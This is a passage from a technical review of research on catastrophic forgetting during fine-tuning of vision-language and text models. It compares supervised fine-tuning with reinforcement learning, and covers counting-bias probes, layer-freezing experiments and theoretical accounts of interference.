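Scores also usually recovered only part of the way to their starting level, and the clock stage lowered them again. Some abilities may therefore have suffered real damage, although Zhu and colleagues suggest that pathology training simply introduced its own, milder format bias.

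Recovery also makes the usual measure of forgetting depend on which task comes last. Zhu and colleagues averaged their main results over three task orders, one ending with clocks, one with counting and one with birds. Two of these last tasks were especially harmful to other scores, and the final measurements were taken before any later task could reverse the loss.

### The counting-bias probe

Zhu and colleagues suspected that training on counting had made the model too likely to answer with numbers. The training answers all took the form "There are [number] [objects] in this image", so the model could reduce its loss by favouring that form everywhere. To test this, they measured how strongly the model favoured numbers when the prompt didn't call for counting.

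They took 100 images from a captioning dataset and used the same images for every version of the model. They also listed 38 number tokens, made up of the digits and common number words. The model wrote a caption for each image, always choosing its most probable next token. At every position, before the model added a token, they recorded the probability of the likeliest number token. They averaged these values over each caption, then over the 100 images:

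$$\text{NTB} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left(\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} m_{i,t}\right).$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is the probability of the most likely number token at position $t$ of caption $i$, $n_i$ is that caption's length in tokens, and NTB stands for numeric-token bias. A four-token caption whose most likely number tokens had probabilities of 0.01, 0.60, 0.02 and 0.01 would contribute their mean, 0.16. The measure can rise even if the model never writes a number.

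During counting training, the bias towards numbers rose sharply when the researchers trained the whole language model or all of its MLP layers, but stayed near its starting level when they trained only the attention projections. Across checkpoints and methods, models with a stronger bias generally had lower average held-out scores (rank correlation −0.84). The bias fell after the pathology stage, as the scores recovered.

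The captions changed in the same way. Before training, the model described one image as "A white bed with a tan headboard and white pillows." After the counting stage it wrote "There is 1 pillows in this image", and after the pathology stage it wrote "A white bed with a tan headboard". The model could evidently still recognise the bed after the counting stage, although it mentioned only a pillow.

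The correlation alone can't establish the cause, because it combines checkpoints from a few training runs in which both quantities changed over time. Another comparison also supports the explanation. Zhu and colleagues trained the language model on each skill separately. Training on birds raised the score on that skill by 40.0 points without lowering the held-out benchmark scores, while training on counting raised the score on that skill by 16.3 points and lowered the held-out scores by 7.7. The amount forgotten therefore didn't track the amount learned. The bird answers were option letters, a format that several of the held-out benchmarks also use.

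### Why attention and MLP layers behave differently

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds two updates to it:

$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}.$$

The attention part of layer $l$ produces $a^{(l)}$, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, produces $f^{(l)}$. The final matrix then turns the vector into token scores.

In attention, the query and key matrices determine how much weight each earlier token receives, the value matrix determines what information those tokens contribute, and the output matrix adds the result to the current token's vector. Training these four matrices mainly changes how the model uses the image and the question. For example, it could help the model gather information from every object when counting.

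The MLP processes each token's vector separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot (xW_{\text{up}})\big).$$

The gate and up matrices measure how strongly the input matches thousands of learned patterns. Here $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function and $\odot$ multiplies the two results element by element. For each active pattern, the down matrix adds its own vector, which often makes a group of related words more likely. If training alters the down matrix so that common patterns make numbers more likely, the model will favour numbers on unrelated questions too. With this matrix frozen, training can still change when a pattern is active, but not the vector it adds.

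Zhu and colleagues therefore predicted that freezing the down matrix would reduce forgetting, and tested this. The table shows the changes for LLaVA-OneVision in points, averaged over the three task orders.

| Part trained | Each new skill, right after its training | All five skills, at the end | Held-out benchmarks, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 | +13.0 | −23.3 |
| Attention projections only | +24.9 | +23.1 | −0.6 |
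| Attention without the output matrix | +14.9 | +14.5 | +0.2 |
| All MLP matrices | +31.1 | +15.5 | −15.7 |
| MLP gate and up only | +30.5 | +27.1 | −2.1 |
| Vision encoder only | +9.6 | −0.5 | −10.8 |

Training only the gate and up matrices kept nearly all the learning and avoided most of the forgetting. The number of trainable parameters doesn't explain this. The gate and up matrices have about 3.8 billion parameters, compared with 0.8 billion in the attention projections and 5.7 billion in the full MLP.

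Where the changes occur in the model also fits the explanation. The last four or five of the 28 layers accounted for most of the shift in token scores. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the first 23 layers, the model learned about as much as when they trained all 28, and forgot much less. It learned little when they trained only the last five.

However, the division of labour is not strict. The attention output matrix also adds directly to the vector that determines the next token, yet training it greatly improved learning and caused little forgetting. Direct changes to that vector are therefore not always harmful.

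Selective training also reduced forgetting in the other two models. In LLaVA-NeXT, training the whole language model lowered performance on the held-out benchmarks by 35.9 points, compared with 7.7 for training only attention and 8.7 for training only the gate and up projections. In Qwen2.5-VL, the corresponding changes were −24.6, +0.6 and −4.6 points.

These experiments used the same learning rate for every part of the language model. They don't show whether training all of it at a lower rate would have worked as well. That is a serious possibility, because a lower learning rate removed nearly all the forgetting in the ImageNet experiments.

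### Comparison with standard remedies

Zhu and colleagues compared selective training with four established ways to limit forgetting, all applied to the MLP layers. With LoRA, they merged the added parameters into the model after each stage. Distillation penalized the model when its token probabilities moved away from those of a frozen copy from the previous stage. It compared the two models on the new task's images, so it needed no examples from earlier tasks.

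Weight interpolation averages the original parameters with the fine-tuned ones:

$$W = (1-\beta)W_{\text{base}} + \beta W_{\text{tuned}}.$$

The researchers tried five values of $\beta$ and reported 0.3, which gave the best balance. The fourth remedy, a mixture of experts, kept the original MLP, added a trainable copy and learned how much to use each.

The next table gives average scores after all five training stages, run in the order birds, counting, pathology, text and clocks. The figures differ from the averages above because they cover only this order.

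| Method | Five new skills | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.9 | 76.4 |
| All MLP matrices, no remedy | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| LoRA | 60.8 | 72.2 |
| Distillation | 71.0 | 75.9 |
| Weight interpolation | 70.3 | 75.9 |
| Mixture of experts | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| Attention projections only | 66.6 | 76.5 |
| MLP gate and up only | 73.4 | 76.2 |

Training the gate and up matrices gave the best result on the new skills and almost no forgetting, but distillation and weight interpolation came close. Each method was run only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point on the held-out benchmarks are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The difference in speed is clearer. On the same hardware, gate-and-up training processed 1.45 examples per second, while distillation processed 0.81 because it also has to run the frozen copy of the model.

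LoRA did worst on both measures. It reached only 33.7% on clocks, compared with 72.2% for training only the gate and up projections, and lost 13 points on document questions. In the robot experiments, by contrast, LoRA prevented nearly all the forgetting under GRPO. LoRA often needs a higher learning rate than full training, so different settings might have helped it learn more here.

Distillation also supports the format explanation. It restricts the model's output probabilities but lets all the MLP matrices change, and it still prevented most of the loss.

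### Signs of disruption inside the model

Other evidence suggests that SFT changes more than the form of the answers. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) examined the text model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training on science questions with either SFT or RLVR (using a variant of GRPO). In each model they looked for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task. They considered only attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer.

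To find the circuit, they paired chemistry questions with altered versions, for example with the answer options swapped or a different molecule. They then replaced some of each head's activity on the original question with its activity on the altered one:

$$\tilde{a}_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{altered}}.$$

An optimiser adjusted the values $m_h$, each between 0 and 1, to make the model give the altered question's answer while replacing as few heads as possible. The heads it selected formed the circuit.

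The starting model's circuit had 297 heads, the SFT model's about 265 and the RLVR model's about 296. The SFT circuit contained 52% of the starting circuit's heads and the RLVR circuit 68%. In the runs that scored highest on the new task, these overlaps were 59.0% and 72.5% after two passes through the data. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that SFT reorganises the model more than RLVR does. RLVR preserved more of the circuit even though the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one was larger than with SFT.

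Chance overlap explains part of the contrast. The model has 576 attention heads, so random sets the size of the two circuits (265 and 296 heads) would contain about 46% and 51% of the starting circuit. The larger size of the RLVR circuit therefore accounts for about 5 of the 16 percentage points between the methods. Repeating the search on an unchanged model would show how much overlap to expect when nothing has been lost.

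It is also unclear how relevant the circuits are to forgetting. The researchers identified them on the new science task, so the old abilities may not depend on them. They report that RLVR preserved those abilities better but don't give the benchmark scores. A model may carry out the same task with different heads after training. RLVR also started from the SFT model, so the RLVR model's greater overlap with the original circuit may mean that some heads that dropped out during SFT were still usable.

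For VLMs, the lasting harm to the vision encoder after SFT, described in the previous section, is more direct evidence of damage.

### A loss that depended on how the question was asked

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, nearly reported forgetting that turned out to be an artifact of their test. They used SFT to teach text models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. Accuracy on commonsense questions was 3.0 points lower after fine-tuning, and it fell in all twelve models they compared. Changing only the random seed could move their overall score by 7.7 points, but noise alone would be unlikely to produce a loss in all twelve.

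These tests had let the models reason at length before answering. When the researchers gave them 300 of the same questions and asked for only a letter, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points. That is about five questions, so it is better described as no loss than as an improvement. The models still had the knowledge but used it less successfully in long answers.

Other apparent losses came from missing answer lines. The models were prompted to end with the answer on its own line, but the fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 often left that line out. The table compares its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those where it included the line.

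| Type of question | Before SFT, all | After SFT, all | Before SFT, with answer line | After SFT, with answer line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 92.9 | 83.3 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Commonsense | 82.4 | 75.8 | 82.8 | 78.8 |
| Logic | 42.6 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 39.5 |

Among answers with the line, the maths deficit almost disappears, but 4.0 points of the 6.6-point commonsense deficit remain. The comparison probably makes the fine-tuned model look somewhat better than it is, because a model may be more likely to finish properly on questions it finds easy.

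The grader caused errors too. An early version took the last option mentioned in the response as the answer, so it could mark a correct answer wrong if the response mentioned other options afterwards. On one test, this produced a false difference of 29.8 points between models. The grader also read 17.500, which is how Greek writes 17,500, as 17.5.

### Which tests can tell the difference?

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy measured at one point in training can't distinguish erased from hidden knowledge. Researchers can begin by reading a sample of the wrong answers, counting those the grader couldn't parse, and regrading those by hand. This identifies correct answers in the wrong format, but not abilities the model has stopped using.

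Changing the prompt can reveal some abilities that are only hidden. If accuracy returns when the model is asked to answer with only a letter, it had not lost the knowledge. But the new prompt must suit the task. In the Greek experiments, asking for only a letter cut the starting model's score on logic questions with three possible answers to 29.6%, below chance, because the model needed to reason before answering.

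A model may still have an ability that a new prompt fails to bring out. One of the Greek-trained models never reasoned in English about Greek questions, even when Kirouane and Petrocheilos told it to on 1,000 of them. Yet it reasoned in English on 99.3% of English questions, so testing it only with instructions on Greek questions would have wrongly suggested that the ability was gone.

Brief retraining is a stronger test. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a text model's accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers then retrained it for one pass on half of the old task's data and tested it on the other half, where accuracy recovered. Retraining could restore the way the model answered but not supply the knowledge needed for the test half, so the model had kept that knowledge.

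The same test would work for a VLM that appears to have forgotten bird species. Researchers could retrain it on some species and test it on others. They would also need to retrain a model that had never learned the species, because some of the improvement might be new learning. If the model that once knew the species did no better than this comparison model, that would be good evidence that the knowledge had been erased.

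After training a model on counting, Zhu and colleagues trained it on pathology, an unrelated task. This approach uses no examples of the old skill, so any recovery is unlikely to be relearning, provided the new task doesn't teach that skill. If scores stay low, the result is ambiguous, because the new task may have introduced another unsuitable answer format.

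## Why does training on another's correct answers disturb old abilities?

In the jigsaw experiment, SFT made the models much worse at finding objects in photographs. The final answers in the training data were all correct, so wrong labels can't explain the damage. To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues, who ran the experiment, studied how one training step changes the probability of an unrelated answer. Two theoretical papers from October 2026 examine the wording of the reference answers and the problem-solving strategies behind them.

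### How one training step changes another answer

A model uses the same parameters for every task, so a step that makes a jigsaw solution more likely also changes its answers to other questions. Let $u$ be a new training example, consisting of a prompt, the answer so far and the next reference token. Let $v$ be an old example of the same kind, such as one token of a correct object-finding answer. A step of SFT on $u$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probability of the old token by approximately

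$$\Delta\log\pi(v) \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(v)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(u).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the old token becomes more likely. If they point in opposite directions, it becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues split this expression into three terms, following an earlier analysis of text models:

$$\Delta\log\pi(v) \approx \eta\,\mathcal{A}(v)\,\mathcal{K}(v,u)\,\mathcal{G}(u).$$

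$\mathcal{G}(u)$ is the push that the training step gives to the model's token scores on the new example. If the reference token has probability $p$, its entry is $1-p$, and the entry for every other token is minus that token's probability. $\mathcal{A}(v)$ has the same form for the old token, and measures how sensitive that token's log-probability is to changes in the scores. The empirical neural tangent kernel, $\mathcal{K}(v,u)$, is a matrix that describes how much a push to the scores on the new example also changes the scores on the old one through the shared parameters.

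Suppose a model can begin an answer in only two ways, with a structured record or with a plain list. On an old object-finding question, it gives the record a probability of 0.9, which is the right choice. The new jigsaw answer begins with a list, which the model expects with a probability of only 0.2. With the record first in each pair, the terms are $\mathcal{A}(v) = (0.1, -0.1)$ and $\mathcal{G}(u) = (-0.8, 0.8)$. If a push on the new question carries over equally to both scores on the old one, the kernel is a number $k$ times the identity matrix. With $\eta k = 0.1$, the log-probability of the record changes by

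$$0.1 \times (0.1 \times -0.8 + -0.1 \times 0.8) = -0.016,$$

so its probability falls from 0.9 to about 0.885. If the model had already expected the list with a probability of 0.9, the push would have been $(-0.1, 0.1)$ and the fall would have been eight times smaller, to about 0.898.

The probability a model assigns to a training answer can affect interference as much as the kernel does, because it changes the length of $\mathcal{G}$. When the reference token has a probability of 0.99, that length is at most 0.014. At a probability of 0.01, it is between 1.0 and 1.4, about a hundred times as large. Zhang and colleagues argue that differences in interference must come mainly from the kernel because $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{G}$ have a limited size, but that limit doesn't make them constant.

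*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same decomposition and points out that the kernel still treats the model as a black box. The kernel summarises how strongly two examples interact, but doesn't identify the layers responsible. The experiments in the previous section that froze different parts of the language model give more information about which layers those are.

### Measuring interference from bare answers

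The kernel has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so computing it in full would be very expensive. Zhang and colleagues calculate a lower bound instead. The change in log-probability can't exceed the product of the sizes of the three terms and the learning rate. They divide the observed change by the two terms that are easy to compute, and square the result:

$$\text{LBK} = \frac{\big(\Delta\log\pi(v)\big)^2}{\|\mathcal{A}(v)\|^2\,\|\mathcal{G}(u)\|^2}.$$

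(The formula leaves out the learning rate, which doesn't affect comparisons between runs at the same rate.)

For the old examples, they used the starting model's own answers to object-finding questions, which test the ability that suffered most. They then ran SFT on jigsaw answers without reasoning, on answers with GPT-4o's reasoning, and on answers with reasoning from the model they had trained with RLVR. The bound settled within a few dozen steps in each run, and was much higher for answers without reasoning than for the other two. Text models trained on maths and on science questions showed the same pattern.

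Zhang and colleagues explain that a bare answer doesn't connect the new task to what the model can already do, so its output has to change abruptly. They also measured the perplexity of the list of digits alone on 100 puzzles, and found it was lower on nearly every puzzle when reasoning came before the digits. GPT-4o's reasoning can't have lowered it by giving away the solution, because the researchers had told GPT-4o not to state the order of the pieces. It wrote up to 150 words about features such as which edges or colours might continue from one piece to another.

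The position of the digits may also contribute. In both a bare jigsaw answer and an object-finding answer, the digits come soon after the image and the question. If the model writes a paragraph of reasoning first, the digits appear in a different context, and training on them may carry over less to object-finding. Most of the loss then also comes from ordinary words, which dilutes the training on digits. Zhang and colleagues suggest this dilution as a reason the models needed many more steps to learn from answers with reasoning. Part of the advantage of reasoning is therefore that the model learns more slowly per step.

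The bound is a limited measure of forgetting. A low value doesn't prove that the kernel is small, since the push may miss the parts of the kernel where the overlap is strong. Squaring removes the sign, so the bound is the same whether the old answer became more or less likely. Dividing by the size of $\mathcal{G}$ removes the effect of surprise. In the example above, the bound is 0.01 whether the model gave the list a probability of 0.2 or 0.9, although the old answer lost eight times as much in the first case.

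### Why familiar answers may do less harm

The direction of the interference matters as well as its size. The first formula in this section multiplies two gradients, and the result doesn't depend on their order. Zhang and colleagues state this as a symmetry theorem:

$$\Delta\log\pi(v)\ \text{after a step on}\ u \;\approx\; \Delta\log\pi(u)\ \text{after a step on}\ v.$$

If learning to find objects makes a certain style of jigsaw reasoning more likely, then learning that jigsaw reasoning should make the object-finding answers more likely too.

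They use the theorem to explain why low-perplexity training answers cause less forgetting. If a jigsaw answer has low perplexity under the starting model, the model's earlier training must have made that answer likely, even though it had never seen a jigsaw puzzle. Because this influence is symmetric, training on the answer should support the earlier knowledge, or at least do it little harm. GPT-4o's reasoning had much higher perplexity under the starting model than the RLVR-trained model's answers did, and SFT on the latter caused less forgetting.

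This argument holds only if the kernel stays roughly the same from pre-training to fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues consider that reasonable because fine-tuning is so much shorter. Even with a stable kernel, low perplexity doesn't show that any particular ability, such as finding objects, helped to make the answer likely, because it reflects the combined effect of everything the model learned before. A familiar answer might agree with most of the model's knowledge and still conflict with the one ability being tested.

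A more direct test is to measure whether the old answers stay likely during training. During SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning, the perplexity of the starting model's object-finding answers rose steadily, meaning they became less likely. During SFT on the RLVR-trained model's answers, that perplexity fell for the 3-billion-parameter model and stayed low for the 7-billion-parameter one. This supports the claim about direction. However, the smaller model's object-finding accuracy dropped from 88.8% to 84.6% even as its old answers became more likely, so the probability of old answers is only a rough guide to whether a skill survives.

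The results on the smaller model also show that the kernel bound can't predict forgetting by itself. GPT-4o's reasoning generally had a lower bound there than the RLVR-trained model's answers, yet it caused more forgetting. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra forgetting to that reasoning's high perplexity. The decomposition can explain this simply without the symmetry theorem, because surprising tokens produce a larger $\mathcal{G}$, which the bound divides out.

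These formulas describe a single small step. When the researchers doubled the learning rate, SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning reduced the smaller model's object-finding accuracy to 0.1% within 100 steps, before the model could solve even a tenth of the puzzles. At the original rate, object-finding accuracy was still 74.2% after 4,100 steps. A score can collapse suddenly once a different answer format becomes the most likely one, and the single-step formulas don't predict when that will happen.

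Of the three explanations, this is the only one whose developers tested it on vision-language models. They used two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, one new visual task, and one old ability for the kernel measurements.

### How a preference for certain words can change the answer

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, ask whether the wording of correct answers can cause forgetting by itself. They study a much simpler model, which answers a question with two possible meanings by choosing one token. Each meaning has $M$ tokens that express it equally well, such as "Yes" and "yes". The prompt is a vector $x$ of fixed features, and the score of token $a$ is $w_a \cdot x$. They split the weights into two parts:

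$$w_a = \alpha^{(\text{meaning of } a)} + \beta_a.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average weight of all tokens with the same meaning. The remainder, $\beta_a$, is the model's preference for one wording over the others. Because $\alpha$ is an average, these remainders add up to zero within each meaning.

Take a satellite image that shows no airport, and the question of whether there is one. Suppose the model has learned from its latest training data to write "Yes" with a capital letter. Its scores might be:

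| Token | Score for meaning | Score for style | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 27.6% |
| "no" | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 27.6% |
| "Yes" | 0.5 | +0.8 | 1.3 | 37.3% |
| "yes" | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 7.5% |

The model still scores the right meaning 0.5 higher, but "Yes" has the highest total, so a model that always picks its most likely token will give the wrong answer. If it sampled instead, it would be right 55% of the time, because the two correct tokens together are more likely than the two wrong ones. This kind of forgetting depends partly on how the developer sets the model to select tokens.

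Learning to prefer "Yes" over "yes" disturbs old abilities even when the answer is yes, because the model learns the preference from features of the new prompts, and some of those features have nothing to do with the right answer. If the new task consists of satellite images, the model may come to favour "Yes" whenever it receives a satellite image.

According to the paper's first theorem, for the same model and prompt, SFT and RLVR push the model's choice of meaning in the same direction. The RLVR push equals the SFT push multiplied by the probability that the model already gives to the correct meaning. If that probability is 0.1, RLVR moves the model a tenth as far.

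The next theorem is about style. Starting from a model with no preferences among equivalent tokens, RLVR creates none. The tokens for the right answer have equal probabilities and earn equal rewards, so they receive equal updates. SFT copies the teacher's preferences. If the teacher uses token $a$ in a fraction $\rho(a)$ of the answers with that meaning, the average change in the part of $\beta_a$ unrelated to the right answer is

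$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\rho(a) - \frac{1}{M}\right)\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average prompt in the new task. With two equivalent tokens and a teacher that writes "Yes" 90% of the time, each step adds $0.2\,\eta\mu$ to the weights for "Yes" and subtracts the same amount from those for "yes". There is no such drift if the teacher uses both equally, or if the average prompt is zero.

The main theorem shows that this drift can cause errors. RLVR and SFT both start from a model that answers an old task perfectly and has no stylistic preferences. The new task follows the same rule for what counts as correct, but its average prompt isn't zero, and the teacher's strongest preference is greater for one meaning than for the other. Under these conditions, RLVR makes no errors on either task, while SFT makes some on both for at least a short period of training. The proof also assumes normally distributed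 prompts and updates averaged over every possible prompt.

In a numerical example with a million training steps, the guaranteed period covered only the first three. Errors kept growing until about step 800, when they peaked at 13.4% on the old task and 19.4% on the new one. By the end, they had fallen to 1.25% and 1.81%. The model's preference for certain tokens remained, but its preference for the right meaning had grown large enough to outweigh it. Liang and colleagues prove that both error rates eventually approach zero if the steps are small enough, so the forgetting in this model is temporary.

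### Does the style result hold for real reinforcement learning?

The theorem that RLVR does not change style assumes exact gradients. Computing an exact gradient requires adding up the rewards of every possible answer, weighted by each answer's probability. This is easy with a handful of tokens but impossible with whole sentences, so in practice RLVR estimates the gradient from a few rollouts.

The theorem doesn't hold for sampled gradients. Suppose the right answer is yes, the model is equally likely to output "Yes" and "yes", and a single rollout produces "Yes". The reward makes "Yes" more likely and "yes" less likely. These changes cancel out on average, but each one leaves one spelling slightly more likely than the other, and after that the theorem no longer guarantees that later changes will cancel. Averaging over more rollouts makes the random changes smaller but doesn't remove them.

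Liang and colleagues simulated training on eight tasks in sequence, varying the number of sampled answers per prompt from 1 to 1,024. They used a simple algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't compare answers within a group. As the number of answers grew, forgetting came closer to its level with exact gradients. When they averaged each update over 10,000 prompts, forgetting stayed low even with few answers per prompt. Sampling therefore weakens RLVR's advantage in this model but doesn't remove it.

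The assumption that the model starts with no preferences is harder to defend, because a real starting model gives some wordings much higher probability than others. Exact RLVR can widen these differences, since its update to each token's score is proportional to the token's current probability. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6, "yes" has 0.3 and the wrong answers share 0.1, the score for "Yes" increases twice as much as the score for "yes", although both are correct.

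Simulations also confirmed the role of the two ingredients. Making the teacher's wording uniform or setting the average prompts to zero eliminated the gap between SFT and RLVR for averaged updates. With only 25 prompts per task, SFT still made more errors than RLVR, because a small sample of prompts and reference answers adds its own random drift.

These were all simulations of the simple linear model, so they don't show how much forgetting in VLMs comes from style. The theory does fit the counting bias that Zhu and colleagues found in VLMs. It also predicts less forgetting if developers express the same correct answers in a balanced variety of wordings.

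### Which strategies survive training?

Two correct answers can also differ in how they reach the result. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, analyse a model that first chooses a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Training on one problem changes the choice of strategy on another according to their overlap $c$, which measures how similar the model's internal features are for the two prompts. For an old question $x'$ and training problems $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each strategy $z$ has a total support of

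$$\text{RLVR:}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x',x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[z\ \text{works on}\ x_i], \qquad \text{SFT:}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x',x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[z\ \text{is the one demonstrated for}\ x_i].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. After training converges, only the strategies with the most support remain. With RLVR, they keep their relative probabilities from the starting model.

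Suppose a model learns to count objects arranged in neat rows. It can multiply rows by columns or point to each object in turn, and both strategies always work. On an old question about scattered birds, only pointing gives the right answer. On this question, the starting model multiplies with probability 0.6, points with 0.3 and guesses with 0.1. If all the training problems overlap equally with the old question, RLVR gives multiplying and pointing equal support. It removes guessing, and the probability of pointing rises to 0.33. If the teacher always multiplied, the probability of pointing falls to zero under SFT, and the model can no longer count the birds.

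RLVR can also lose a strategy. If pointing had failed on some of the training photographs, RLVR would have favored multiplying, and pointing would have disappeared. SFT would have kept both strategies if the teacher had used them equally often.

The result for RLVR also requires a small penalty on the KL divergence from the trained model to the starting model. Without the penalty, Cheng and colleagues note, RLVR keeps only the working strategies that were most likely at the start. In the example, it would always multiply, like the model trained with SFT. Many recent RLVR recipes omit the penalty, so they may be less safe than the theorem suggests. The theorem also assumes that the model's features stay fixed and that the features of different training problems are independent.

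Cheng and colleagues looked for changes in strategy in real text models. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the base model Qwen3-14B and from a copy trained on maths with RLVR, then used another language model to group the answers by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the base model used three methods, while all 16 answers after RLVR used the same one. However, 12.7% of the answers after RLVR used a method that hadn't appeared among the base model's 16 answers to that question. Some of these methods may have been rare in the base model and become more common through RLVR.

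This analysis supports the idea that RLVR shifts the balance between strategies, but it also shows that RLVR narrows the range of strategies. It didn't cover models trained with SFT, so the claim that SFT keeps only the demonstrated strategies has less direct support.

### When the teacher suits the student

The theory implies that the effect of SFT depends on how well the teacher's strategies match the student's. Cheng and colleagues trained two text models, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same 40,000 maths solutions by a teacher model, Qwen3-32B. Only Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the teacher. They also trained both students on maths with GRPO. The table gives some of the models' scores in per cent.

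| Test | Qwen, start | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RLVR | Gemma, start | Gemma, SFT | Gemma, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
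| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |

Gemma got worse after SFT on all 14 tests outside maths, while Qwen got worse on ten and better on four. On graduate-level science, SFT raised Qwen's score by 13.7 points and RLVR raised it by only 4.9. A version of Qwen trained with RLVR on both maths and programming scored 49.7%, still well below the SFT version. This is consistent with the theory, since SFT should help wherever the teacher's strategies also work on the other task. Long reasoning learned from maths solutions could well help with hard science questions.

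RLVR also lowered Gemma's scores on ten of the 14 tests, as many as SFT lowered for Qwen, but most of the drops were much smaller. Qwen lost 8.2 points on tool use, while Gemma, trained on the same problems, gained 9.3. In one failure, Qwen called a tool correctly, then made up the tool's replies and repeated the call. That looks more like a failure to stop than the loss of a strategy.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen kept more of its abilities because the teacher's methods were closer to its own. This is plausible, but the Gemma student had already been through instruction tuning and the Qwen student hadn't, so Gemma's scores on tests such as HaluEval had further to fall. Repeating the experiment with a Gemma teacher would show whether the Gemma student then keeps more of its abilities.

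The scores also exaggerate how much SFT damages the choice of strategy. HaluEval questions require a yes or no, so a score of 0.0% almost certainly means the models didn't answer in the required form. The learning rate was also 50 times higher for SFT ($5\times10^{-5}$) than for RLVR ($10^{-6}$), a larger difference than in the VLM experiments where a lower rate prevented most of the forgetting.

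All of these tests used text. The closest evidence from VLMs comes from Yu and colleagues, who found an advantage in training on reasoning in the student's own style. Such reasoning also has lower perplexity, so their result fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation equally well.

### Separating the explanations

The three explanations are compatible, since a single set of reference answers could be improbable under the model, uniform in wording and limited to one strategy. But they imply different choices of training answers. If perplexity is the cause, the answers should be ones the model could easily have generated. If the cause is style, they should balance equivalent wordings, and if it is strategy, they should include several valid methods.

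Zhang and colleagues conclude from their mixture of jigsaw answers with and without reasoning that varying the style does little to prevent forgetting. But the final lists in that mixture all had the same form, so the experiment didn't vary the wording of the answer itself.

A better test would rewrite one set of correct answers in two ways, once in several wordings that the model gives low probability and once in the single wording that it gives the highest probability. If the varied version caused less forgetting, that would favour the style theory over the perplexity argument. To test the strategy theory, researchers could have a teacher solve each problem by several methods, keeping the wording and perplexity as similar as possible. They would need to measure accuracy on old questions that only one of the methods can solve.

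## Which part of reinforcement learning protects old abilities?

GRPO differs from SFT in several ways that might limit forgetting. It trains the model on its own answers, which usually include reasoning. It also uses wrong answers as well as right ones, and often includes a KL penalty. Several groups have removed or isolated these features to find out which one matters, but they disagree. Most of them worked with text models.

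### The KL penalty and written reasoning

The penalty is an obvious candidate because it is meant to keep the model close to a reference model. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven visual tasks in turn. They repeated their GRPO run without the penalty, and then with the penalty but without written reasoning. The MMMU and MMLU-Pro scores in the table are for a model that reasons before answering.

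| Test | Start | GRPO | No KL penalty | No reasoning in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven tasks | 49.5 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| MMMU | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 | 48.9 |
| POPE, reasoning first | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 | 85.3 |
| POPE, direct answer | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 | 88.7 |

Neither change lowered the seven-task average by more than 0.6 points, and SFT's average was only 54.0. So neither the penalty nor the reasoning seems to be the main protection for the trained tasks.

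The result for the penalty is less certain than the one for reasoning. Without the penalty, training became unstable on the last three tasks, and the researchers restarted from earlier checkpoints until a run converged, so the 59.5 leaves out the failed attempts. The model also became much worse at saying whether an object was in an image (POPE) when it reasoned first, although its direct answers were better than before training. It could evidently still recognise the objects, but its reasoning now led it to report ones that weren't there.

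Other groups also found that RLVR can limit forgetting without the penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) left it out of their main experiments and still saw little forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with and without it in four text models. The balance of learning and forgetting was similar, except when they trained the Llama models to follow instructions.

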